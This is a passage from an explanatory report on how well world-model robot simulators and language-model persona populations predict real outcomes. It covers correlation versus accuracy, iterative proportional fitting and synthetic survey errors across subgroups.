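The correlation r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. Suppose three policies succeed in 50, 60 and 70% of simulated trials and in 20, 35 and 50% of real ones. The simulated scores differ from their average by −10, 0 and 10, and the real ones by −15, 0 and 15. The top of the fraction is 300 and the bottom is √(200 × 450), also 300, so r is 1. Yet the simulated scores are too high by 30, 25 and 20 points, or 25 on average. If the company deploys any policy that scores at least 70% in simulation, it will deploy the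 third one, which fails in half of its real trials.

Correlation can also be near 1 when the order is wrong. For example, one poor policy and three good ones might have success rates of 10, 80, 81 and 82% in simulation and 5, 72, 70 and 68% in reality. The simulator ranks the three good policies in reverse order, but r is 0.997 because the poor policy lies so far from the others that it practically determines the fitted line.

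Two other measures detect this. Spearman's correlation compares the policies' ranks instead of their scores. A rank violation is a pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and researchers often weight it by the gap in the two policies' real-world performance. One summary averages each policy's worst violation.

| | Three policies | Four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.997 |
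| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average worst rank violation | 0 points | 2.5 points |
| Average absolute error | 25 points | 9.5 points |

The measure that matters depends on the decision. The top-scoring policy in simulation is also the best real policy in the first example, and is 4 points worse than the best in the second. Either simulator is therefore good enough for picking a candidate to try on the real robot, but not for deciding whether the robot is ready. If the error is as regular as in the first example, a few real trials can reveal the line and allow the error to be corrected. Methods such as SureSim combine simulated and real trials more carefully.

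### How a world model scores a policy

Scoring a policy in a world model runs as a loop. The policy receives a camera image and chooses an action. The world model takes the recent images and the action and generates the next few frames, which go back to the policy as if they came from a camera. After perhaps half a minute, a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) grades the video. No one has to build the scene by hand or put objects back after each attempt.

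One source of error is that a world model usually receives real frames during training but its own earlier predictions during a test, so small mistakes build on one another. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training its model partly on frames that the model has half-generated. It also mixes in frames from real recordings to keep the link between an action and its effect correct. In a small test with a robot pushing objects, leaving out the real frames raised the pixel error in later frames about fivefold.

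Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, measured how far generated images drift from real ones over 40 seconds, using a standard distance on which lower is better. For one video model, the distance rose from 220 in the first eight seconds to 317 in the last eight. Adding a memory of the opening frame and earlier stretches of video cut these figures to 41 and 122, but the distance still roughly tripled.

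The generated video also has to follow the robot's actions. If it doesn't, the world model will give every policy about the same score, even if the images are sharp. Ma and colleagues compared ways of giving a world model the actions by measuring how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A model given no action information scored 0.158. Supplying the actions through the model's attention layers raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing them as maps aligned with the image raised it to 0.353.

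Common measures of video quality can therefore mislead. Ma and colleagues had people grade simulated episodes on whether they ended the same way as the real ones and looked right, then checked which automatic measures agreed with the grades. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the grades. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but is useless for testing a robot. The study's headline figure is 324,000 simulated rollouts, but these are short segments, with 20 to 30 in a complete episode, so they amount to about 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes.

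The grader adds its own error. When Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, their correlation with real results fell from 0.989 to 0.944. Ma and colleagues trained a grader that gave the same mark as people on a four-point scale for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

### How closely the scores match real results

According to Wang and colleagues, Ctrl-World and a Google team using the video generator Veo both tested policies inside large video models in 2025. The 2026 studies are larger or more systematic, but they compare their scores with different things. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a world model from 30,110 hours of demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot and report a correlation of 0.99 between success in their model and success in LIBERO, which is itself a physics simulator.

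| Study | Policies | Tasks and trials | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated runs from the opening frames of real episodes | A leaderboard of real-robot results | r = 0.989 for graded progress, 0.901 for plain success |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starting positions each | Real trials from the same positions | Strong correlation; scores slightly too high on 3 tasks |
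| Ma and colleagues | Checkpoints from one family of policies | 4 tasks, split into subtasks | Real success rates | Rival models often too high; their own closer |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 100 simulated and 20 real trials per configuration | Real success rates | Strong correlation |
| Davies and colleagues | Not comparable | LIBERO tasks | Another simulator | r = 0.99 |

The PrimeSim result shows that a world model can reproduce a physics simulator's results, which is useful to anyone who trusts that simulator, but it is not evidence about real robots. If LIBERO makes a task too easy, a world model that matches it perfectly will too. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their model still trails its competitors in fine-grained local accuracy.

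Jeon and colleagues have the strongest evidence on ranking. They trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and took their real results from RoboArena, a benchmark that many sites run on the same kind of robot. The Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the real one was 0.970, about what you would get by swapping two neighbours in a list of eight. The whole exercise took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

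Much of the agreement depends on the grading scheme. Objects in the generated video sometimes vanish, and a success-or-failure grade then counts the run against the policy. Jeon and colleagues therefore grade each run from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the robot was doing well when the video broke down. With success-or-failure grades, r falls from 0.989 to 0.901. Both figures are also imprecise because they come from only eight policies. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.54 to 0.98 for the lower figure and about 0.94 to 0.998 for the higher one. Even if the higher figure is right, it is a correlation between progress grades and leaderboard positions, so the warehouse company can't learn from it how often any of the eight robots would succeed.

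Studies that compare success rates tend to find the simulated task easier than the real one. Wang and colleagues saw this on rope threading, mug grasping and pile sweeping, though not on pushing a T-shaped block. They reasonably argue that a slight bias does little harm if the purpose is to choose between policies. But each of their data points averages 20 trials, so at success rates near 50%, two policies have to differ by 20 or 30 percentage points before the comparison is reliable.

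Ma and colleagues found the same tendency in models from a public competition, several of which predicted success with too much confidence. They attribute this to generated videos that look plausible but don't show bad actions failing. A real robot drops the banana if its grip is a few millimetres off, but a video model may show the banana in the basket, as in most recordings of that movement. Their own model stayed closer to the real success rates. This may be partly due to its training data, since about half of the benchmark's recordings came from policies that sometimes failed. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% is in an average of six video measures, including aesthetic quality, not in the error in predicted success.

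World models can also underestimate how well a robot performs. The vanishing objects in *RoboWorld* make real successes show up as failures in simulation, so a developer can't correct the scores just by subtracting a few points from each one.

### Scenes missing from the world model's data

The warehouse company wants to know whether these results hold in a place the world model has never seen. A good correlation on familiar scenes does not show that they will. Suppose every recording used to train the world model shows dry cardboard on rough shelves, but the new shelves are slick. A policy that pushes hard and fast may beat a gentler one in the generated video, as it did in all the recorded warehouses, but lose to it on the real shelves.

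Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting positions from the same distribution as the world model's training data, so their correlations were measured only under conditions similar to those in training. Ma and colleagues tried unfamiliar containers, foods and table surfaces, and show generated videos that look right, including one in which the food spills, but they give no success rates for these cases. Davies and colleagues report that their model adapts to a new kind of robot within only 100 to 200 steps of further training, but this training requires recordings from that robot.

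The scenes in Lu and colleagues' tests were new to the policies, but their simulator starts from a photograph of the room, so it could not have simulated a place that nobody had visited.

The main result of Jeon and colleagues comes closest to a real test, because the RoboArena scenes were outside the world model's training data and the ranking was still nearly right. Each simulated run began from a real camera image, so the result is encouraging for a developer who can photograph the new site. It is weaker evidence for a site with unusual physics, because the robot setup was familiar and the scenes were places where people had chosen to put such a robot.

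Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to place the robot in eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, an underwater station, a mine tunnel and an operating room. They started from 175 real images and kept 746 edited ones after checking them by hand. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which they take to imply that developers could rely on such tests before sending robots to these places.

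The figure doesn't support that, because no robot performed the tasks in a spacecraft or a mine, and the comparison is with results from ordinary rooms. It shows that the order of the eight policies hardly changed when the background did. The result would be the same if the world model had treated the underwater station as a kitchen that only looked different, and if objects float or drift there, the order should perhaps change. Some of the eight settings are out of reach, but an aeroplane cabin and a construction site are not, and a few dozen real trials in each would show whether the ranking holds.

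## How a population of personas is built

Developers who need simulated people have a language model act as personas, because nobody has equations for customers' behavior like the physical laws used to simulate moving objects. This takes five steps: choosing which attributes to describe, giving each persona a value for every attribute, writing the description, prompting the model to act as that person, and collecting the answers. Developers can take the attributes and values from data about real people. A language model usually writes the descriptions and always produces the answers.

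Four systems differ mainly in the data they start from. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), starts from census tables. Synthia, described in *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025), turns Bluesky posts into life stories. MetaPersona, by Ye and colleagues, uses published studies of human subjects. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents programs that write a varied set of personas for any situation a developer names.

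| System | Starting data | What the language model adds | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Personas | Census tables and name frequencies | A profile and several descriptions | Match the population's proportions |
| Synthia | Posts by real Bluesky users | A life story and a guess at age, sex and so on | Resemble real individuals |
| MetaPersona | Census records and 11,638 studies | Many of the numbers linking attributes | Include the attributes that matter for a question |
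| Persona Generators | A short description of a situation | Nearly everything | Cover the range of possible people |

### Choosing the people and their attributes

A developer has to decide whom the personas represent before choosing their attributes, and many researchers leave this vague. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Twenty-seven studies (43%) targeted an undefined "general population", and only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. In 38 studies (60%), the experimental setting did not resemble how people really use language models. Some researchers, for example, gave the model a list of a person's political views, which few users would type. A third of the studies reused an existing persona collection unchanged.

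These figures measure what researchers reported, not how accurate their personas were. A study can discuss representativeness and still have a poor sample, and representativeness hardly applies to the 11% of studies that simulated fictional people such as film characters. The review covers only conference papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it may not reflect practice in market research. Still, a developer who borrows personas from this literature often won't be able to find out whom they represent.

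Gender was the most common attribute, mentioned in 25 of the studies, followed by age (19) and race or ethnicity (17). Only five mentioned language, so a retailer worried about AAVE speakers would find few examples to follow. About half of the studies named no such attributes in their main text.

Common attributes may also have little to do with the behaviour a developer wants to predict. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which persona attributes explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements. MetaPersona therefore picks attributes from published evidence. A language model reads each study's title and abstract and records which attributes the researchers linked, in which direction and, if stated, how strongly. To predict who believes false news, for example, the system retrieves the 100 studies that look most relevant, has a model choose the best 20, and merges their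 findings into a graph. It then selects the few attributes with the most links both to demographics and to the outcome, such as a person's habit of questioning a first intuition. This approach is sensible, but it depends on social scientists having already studied something close to the developer's question.

### Assigning values with iterative proportional fitting

The usual way to assign values is much older than language models. Census offices publish totals for each area, such as how many residents are young and how many live in the countryside, but often not how many are both. Iterative proportional fitting estimates the missing combinations from these totals and a sample of individual records. Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits Deming and Stephan with first proposing it in 1940, and *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026)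 still calls it a common method. It works like this:

1. Count the sample in a table with one cell for each combination of attributes.
2. Multiply every cell in a row by the published total for that row divided by its current total.
3. Do the same for the columns, which usually disturbs the rows a little.
4. Repeat until the rows and columns both match, then draw people from the sample in proportion to the final numbers.

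Suppose half the people in a region are young and half are rural. A survey of 100 residents reached too many older people. Its respondents are 4 young rural, 16 young urban, 64 older rural and 16 older urban residents. The young respondents total 20 but should total 50, so the developer multiplies both young counts by 2.5. The older respondents total 80 but should also total 50, so the developer multiplies both older counts by 0.625.

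| | Rural | Urban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Older | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The columns already match, so the procedure stops with 10% of people both young and rural. The link between age and residence in the table comes entirely from the survey, because multiplying rows and columns never changes the ratio (young rural × older urban) / (young urban × older rural), which is 1/16 before and after.

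A developer without a survey can start from a uniform table, with 25 people in each cell. Every row and column already adds up to 50, so the procedure stops immediately, leaving 25% of the population young and rural. Any share from 0 to 50% would also match every published total.

Suppose a new delivery service fails for all young rural customers and works for everyone else. If young rural customers are 10% of all customers, the true failure rate will be 10%, but the population built from the uniform table gives a predicted rate of 25%. This error occurs even if the language model imitates each customer perfectly. Adding more personas doesn't reduce it, and it can't be detected by comparing the population with the published totals.

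*SPEW* (2017), which describes a worldwide collection of synthetic populations, notes that without individual records, the method assumes attributes are independent. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), which polled language-model agents about data centre projects, used the method without them. It started from a uniform table and census totals, and describes the resulting correlations between attributes as realistic. A uniform table contains no correlations, so they could only have come from census tables that cross two or more attributes. The study then tested whether the agents' demographics matched the census. The delivery company's population would also pass this test, unless the test covered combinations of attributes.

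*A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) requires every combination of the fitted attributes to appear at least once in the sample, because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero. If 10% of people are young and rural, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. The fitted population then has none either, and the predicted failure rate is 0%. To match the totals, the procedure also has to remove the older urban people.

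*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) tested whether a language model could write the missing sample, in this case health-survey records for two American states. After fitting, the average divergence from the true distributions was 0.020 to 0.026 with model-written records and 0.007 with real ones, where 0 is a perfect match. These averages compare one attribute at a time, so a population could score well and still have the wrong share of young rural people.

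A safer approach is to use data that already contain combinations of attributes. MetaPersona draws whole records from census samples where possible, so each combination of demographics belongs to a real respondent. The American edition of Nemotron-Personas uses a probabilistic graphical model, which represents attributes and the probabilities linking them, built from selected census tables that cross several attributes. Its million personas cover about 29,000 postal areas and more than 560 occupations. Greco and colleagues report that a language model working without these tables could not reproduce even the distribution of ages. Combinations outside the selected tables may still be inaccurate. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites an audit of the Korean edition whose title begins "Marginal alignment does not guarantee joint-distribution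 fidelity".

### What the language model invents

Censuses don't record temperament, beliefs or taste, so Nemotron-Personas adds personality descriptions as a separate input. MetaPersona draws on 11,638 studies, but most of their abstracts give only the direction of an effect, so a language model estimates its strength. The model also estimates how each trait is distributed, for example whether most people are near the middle. People checked a sample of these estimates against the full papers, but many of the numbers in the population still come from the model rather than directly from the studies.

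A model that fills in attributes freely can badly distort the population. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only a person's answers to a personality test and asked for a full persona. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, made every persona male in all ten runs. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B made 78% of its personas male. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The distortion grows as a model writes more of the persona. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million American personas at four levels of detail. The first level had only age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data that preserve how these traits combine. At the second, a model added income, education and occupation, choosing from the census office's categories. At the third, it added politics and leisure in its own words, and at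 the fourth, it wrote a free-form description.

They then asked the personas how they would vote in the 2024 presidential election. The census-only personas came closest to the real result. Each increase in model-written detail moved the vote to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state, although Donald Trump actually won 31 of them. Adults who don't vote could explain part of the error at every level, but not the shift to the left, because all four levels started from the same demographics. The more detailed personas also preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers* and more expensive green cars to cheaper ones. Those questions had no real answers to compare against, so they show only that the extra detail changed the results. The persona descriptions also became more cheerful as they got longer.

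Synthia bases each persona on a real person's posts to limit how much the model makes up. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 650,000 English-language users who had each posted between 100 and 1,000 times in two years. They set a minimum because the model tended to make things up when it had fewer posts. They then sampled about 3,000 users, removed names, links and replies from their posts, and had a model write each user's life story in the first person.

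A language-model judge, which had been compared with human annotators, checked the stories for contradictions. It found at least one in 18% of Synthia's stories and in 63% of stories from Anthology, an earlier method in which the model invents the narrator's whole life. Of the stories written by people, 4% had contradictions. One Anthology narrator remembers *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* coming out at about the same time, but they were released thirty years apart.

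Personas can each have a consistent story and still be unrepresentative as a group. Bluesky posts seldom state the writer's age or income, so a model estimates them from the finished story. An algorithm then pairs each respondent in a real survey with the most similar persona. The resulting population has roughly the right number of 70-year-olds, but they are all based on people who post often on Bluesky, which most 70-year-olds don't do.

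### From description to answer

The prompt combines the description with a question and an instruction to answer as that person. Batzner and colleagues found prompts that used first-person statements ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids"), instructions beginning "You are", stated preferences, real chat histories, and rows of survey data. Li and colleagues tried several neutral wordings and saw no substantial difference in the results, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to fix a skewed set of personas.

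Paglieri and colleagues use a longer procedure, in which the model first considers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. They also erase its memory after each question, because earlier answers can influence later ones, as they do in surveys of people. The developer then counts the answers, or averages them if they are on a scale.

### Covering the range or matching the proportions

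The uniform table gave a poor estimate of how often the delivery service would fail, but it would be a good way to discover that the service can fail, because a quarter of its personas belong to the group with the problem. A population with realistic proportions can easily miss rare groups. If 1% of customers can order only by landline, 25 personas drawn in proportion have a 22% chance of including even one of them, and the developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance. A stress test looks for things that can go wrong, so it makes sense to cover as many kinds of people as possible. An estimate of how many customers will be affected needs the right proportions.

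Paglieri and colleagues designed their generators for coverage. A language model turns a description such as "clients of food delivery apps in London" into two or three scales on which people differ, such as budget and diet. The program spreads points across those scales, and the model writes a short sketch for each point and expands it into a persona. They searched for good programs with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the best versions. They scored each version by how widely its personas' questionnaire answers varied. The personas vary only along the scales the program receives, so if dialect isn't one of them, the retailer's 25 customers may all write Standard American English, even if they differ widely in other ways.

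The best program was tested on two imaginary products, a meal plan costing $140 a week and a service for people moving to London. Its personas raised 77% and 79% of the problems on a pooled list, compared with 71% and 54% for Nemotron-Personas. The problems included shared fridges too small for a week's meals and rental deposits due before the first salary. The Nemotron personas were Americans drawn from a census-based collection, which put them at an obvious disadvantage in the London test. A program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote once, with the same aim of variety, reached 74% on both products, so developers can get much of the benefit without the long search. The pooled list contains only problems that some simulated customer raised and a language model extracted, so it may omit faults that real customers would find and include some that would not bother them.

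Paglieri and colleagues also argue that coverage and realistic proportions go together. They compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people's answers to a standard personality test. Their personas covered 63% of the human range, compared with 52% for Nemotron-Personas, and the proportions of their personas' answers were closer to the human ones. This is plausible because language models tend to give agreeable, similar answers whatever the persona, and making the personas more different offsets some of that. But the test measured only five personality traits, and a population with a realistic spread of extraversion can still have two and a half times as many young rural customers as it should.

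They also suggest generating a broad population and resampling it later to match any target. For the delivery service, this works if the developer knows each group's share of the target population and weights the group's failure rate by that share, as Pearl and Bareinboim did with age groups.

When all four groups are covered, the simulation gives failure rates of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Weighting those rates by the groups' true shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% gives a predicted overall failure rate of 10%. The simulation cannot supply those shares, which have to come from a detailed census table, sales records or a survey.

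Quality checks can change the proportions again. Developers often discard records that a model or program judges poor, and Greco and colleagues warn that this can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases. The retailer should count its AAVE speakers both before and after filtering.

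## How far synthetic survey answers are from people's answers

Surveys are the most direct way to check a persona population, because researchers can ask people the same questions and compare the answers. Suppose the retailer asks 1,000 synthetic respondents (language models answering as personas) whether they would let an AI agent handle a refund. The overall percentage could be right even if the percentages for younger and older customers are both wrong, and most individual answers could be wrong even if the percentage for every group is right.

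In one of the first comparisons, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of thousands of people who took part in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted about 90% of their votes correctly. But the descriptions included party and ideology, so guessing that each person voted for their own party would also have been right most of the time.

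In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT act as respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the real ones. However, the ratings varied less between personas than between people, and the links between a person's traits and ratings often differed significantly from those in the real survey.

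### Overall percentages

The usual measure of error is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the real and synthetic figures for each possible answer. If 40% of people approve of a policy, 55% disapprove and 5% don't know, and the synthetic figures are 46%, 52% and 2%, the errors are 6, 3 and 3 points and the average is 4.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments by Verasight, a polling company. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic ones failing. But it published its full prompts and tried hard to make the method work.

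The first experiment gave GPT-4o-mini the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents. The model's estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was off by about four points, but on a less familiar question about local zoning rules, it wrongly predicted which side had more support. The third experiment covered 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points.

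For the fourth experiment, the team built the strongest system it could, called THESEUS, which works in five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the individual records of a large census survey.
2. Add facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. Assign each one a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews.
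4. Have GPT-5.4 estimate the probability that this person would give each possible answer to 16 questions.
5. Weight the results so that the sample matches known totals for demographics and political attitudes.

Verasight calls these agents digital twins. The term usually means synthetic respondents each built from detailed data on one real person, but these combine a real person's demographics with estimated politics.

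The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied about sevenfold between questions:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance? | 2.1 |
| Should skilled workers be able to immigrate more easily? | 4.1 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of taxes? | 4.6 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
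| Should the government deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| Would you consider a candidate from a new party? | 10.1 |
| Which should Congress choose: tax cuts, social spending or a lower deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

When the true figure is near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it by about 1.3 points on average, so the first two results are close to what another real poll would give. The other results have much larger errors, and a larger synthetic sample would not help. When Morris and colleagues raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so nearly all of the error was bias.

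They attribute 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error to the statistical models that assigned each agent's politics, because those models missed the true distribution of attitudes by that much. They attribute the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This subtraction is doubtful because errors from two sources partly cancel. If the two errors were independent, the language model's share would be nearer √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5 points. The weighting in the last step also corrects some of the statistical models' error.

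Real surveys also disagree with one another, which makes some synthetic errors look less serious. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a comparison of online survey platforms led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Ben Warner, who is also at Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences. The platforms used identical quotas and questions, yet their estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points. The researchers concluded that synthetic data could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents". A 7-point error against one panel may therefore be no larger than the difference between that panel and another. But a developer can find out why two human panels differ by examining who took part, and the study traced most of the differences between platforms to their participants.

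### Familiar questions and new ones

A model trained on thousands of news reports about Trump's approval rating may just repeat the published figure. Researchers can rule this out with a post-cutoff question, meaning one fielded after the model was trained. The Venezuela question was post-cutoff, and it had the largest error of the 16 questions.

Party loyalty is another possible explanation besides memory, because it tends to settle people's answers to familiar political questions. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in Trump's approval and in voting intentions for Congress. They explain little about whether someone has followed the news from Venezuela. The other questions fit this second explanation better. Americans have argued about statehood for Washington, DC for decades, so the training data must have included plenty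 of polls on it, but the error was nearly twice as large as for the question about Iran, which is more recent and presumably more partisan.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of memory because they kept the subject the same. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, changed the wording slightly, and collected new ratings from people and models. The models' ratings resembled people's significantly less after the change, though the size of the drop varied between models. A small edit can change what an act means, and people apparently noticed this in ways that the models did not. A company that tests a model on well-known questions and then asks it about a new product of its own relies on the kind of generalisation that failed here.

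Forecasting an election is a good test of synthetic survey answers because the model can't have memorised the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts that the company froze five weeks before the vote in 14 competitive races. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a population table calibrated to the 2024 result and to Pew Research Center figures for party identification in 2026. GPT-6 Sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for either party.

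| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The 8.3 points in the first row can't be compared directly with the 6.6 points for THESEUS. The 8.3 is a root-mean-square error, which squares the misses before averaging them and so gives large ones more weight. It also measures error in the margin between the candidates, which is off by four points if one gets two points more than forecast and the other two fewer.

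Much of the error came from a lean in one direction. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points, a fairly small difference over 14 races, but nobody could have done this before the election. The synthetic forecast also took its party figures from recent surveys of people, so it could not have replaced polling altogether. Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for the method, which seems right because a state's previous vote is a strong guide to its next one.

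### Subgroups

An overall percentage can be accurate despite large errors within groups, because those errors can cancel. If a country is split equally between Democrats and Republicans, and 5% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans approve of the president, overall approval is 45%. Synthetic figures of 17% and 73% would also give 45% overall, even though each party's figure is wrong by 12 points.

THESEUS's errors were about this size, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 overall. Its simulated Democrats leaned less to the left than real Democrats, and its simulated Republicans leaned less to the right than real Republicans. In Verasight's first experiment, errors averaged roughly 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents and reached 30 points for some small groups.

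The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the answer was "not really". The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their errors ran in the opposite direction from those of THESEUS. One chapter of the study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

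Differences in method, such as how the model gives its answer, could produce both results. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that has learned these figures and picks the most likely answer for each persona will predict that everyone in the first group supports the policy and nobody in the second does. A model that gives probabilities avoids this, but its probabilities may be too close to 50%.

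| | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Most likely answer for each persona | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Cautious probabilities | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Verasight's experiments fit this explanation. In the first, the model predicted how each persona would respond. On the zoning question, it exaggerated support on both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. THESEUS used probabilities, and its parties moved toward the middle.

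The other difference is where each persona's politics come from. THESEUS assigned party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics. If half the people in a demographic group are Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris and half are Republicans who voted for Trump, drawing party and vote separately gives half of the agents labelled Democrats a Trump vote. Given such contradictory profiles, the language model is likely to return a probability near the middle. A digital twin keeps one person's real party and vote together, so the model can apply whatever stereotype it has learned.

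Separate draws would also explain what Morris and colleagues call a paradox. Their agents' political leanings were too weak by party, but not among Black voters, young people or graduates, who all lean Democratic. Those demographic traits come from real census records. Drawing each political trait separately, based on those records, preserves each demographic group's average politics and weakens only the links between political traits.

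Mixed-up profiles can't be the whole explanation, because the synthetic respondents in the Senate test also understated demographic differences. They got the direction of most divides right, and their group differences had a correlation of 0.79 with those in a CNN poll of voters. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Overcautious probabilities would explain this pattern better than mixed-up profiles.

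*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime and employment. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by scaling every difference by the same factor.

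Ratto also compared the models with a simple alternative, which gives every group the survey's average answer, and the models did worse. This can happen even when a model ranks the groups correctly. If real support is 45% in one group and 55% in another, assigning 50% to both gives an error of 5 points for each group, while a model that answers 35% and 65% is off by 10 points for each. For opinions, then, assuming that an unobserved group resembles everyone else may be more accurate than having a language model answer as its members.

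The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the groups a developer knows least about. On some questions, the models' answers also showed none of the real differences in people's access to services. A retailer that asked synthetic customers whether they could easily reach a collection point might conclude that everybody could.

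### The spread of answers

Synthetic answers usually vary less than people's. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on an American panel and on a digital twin of each participant. They compared 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The standard deviation was smaller among the twins on 154 of them.

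When synthetic answers vary less than real ones, a developer can miss unhappy customers. Suppose real customers rate a service from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, about 8% of customers give it 3 or less. If the synthetic ratings have the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5, only about 1% are that low. A developer who compared only the averages would see no error, but the synthetic survey would have missed most of the customers likely to complain.

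Part of the problem is how researchers collect the ratings, because models that have to give a number tend to choose a safe one. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier and co-authors, 2025), a team from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs instead had the model write in its own words how likely the persona is to buy a product. A second program then measures how close that text is in meaning to a reference statement for each rating from 1 to 5, and converts the similarities into a probability for each rating.

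The team tested the new method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, and reported two scores. The first measures how closely the distribution of synthetic ratings matches the human one. It is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so if 30% of people and 40% of synthetic respondents give a rating of 3 or lower, and no other gap is larger, the score is 0.90. The new method scored above 0.85. Results of this quality could be useful to someone who needs to know roughly how opinions are distributed.

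The second score was 90% of human test-retest reliability. The researchers correlated the average synthetic rating with the average human rating across the products, and compared that with the correlation between two parts of the human sample. The score therefore shows that the method separated more popular concepts from less popular ones nearly as well as a second group of people would have, which is useful to a company choosing which of 20 toothpastes to develop. But as with the robot simulators, a high correlation doesn't mean that the ratings themselves are accurate. The score doesn't mean that 90% of answers were right, and the company can't use it to estimate how many people would say they intend to buy, let alone how many would buy.

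The products also belonged to a familiar category, and the language models' training data presumably included many reviews of toothpaste. The result is less informative about kinds of products that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Links between attitudes

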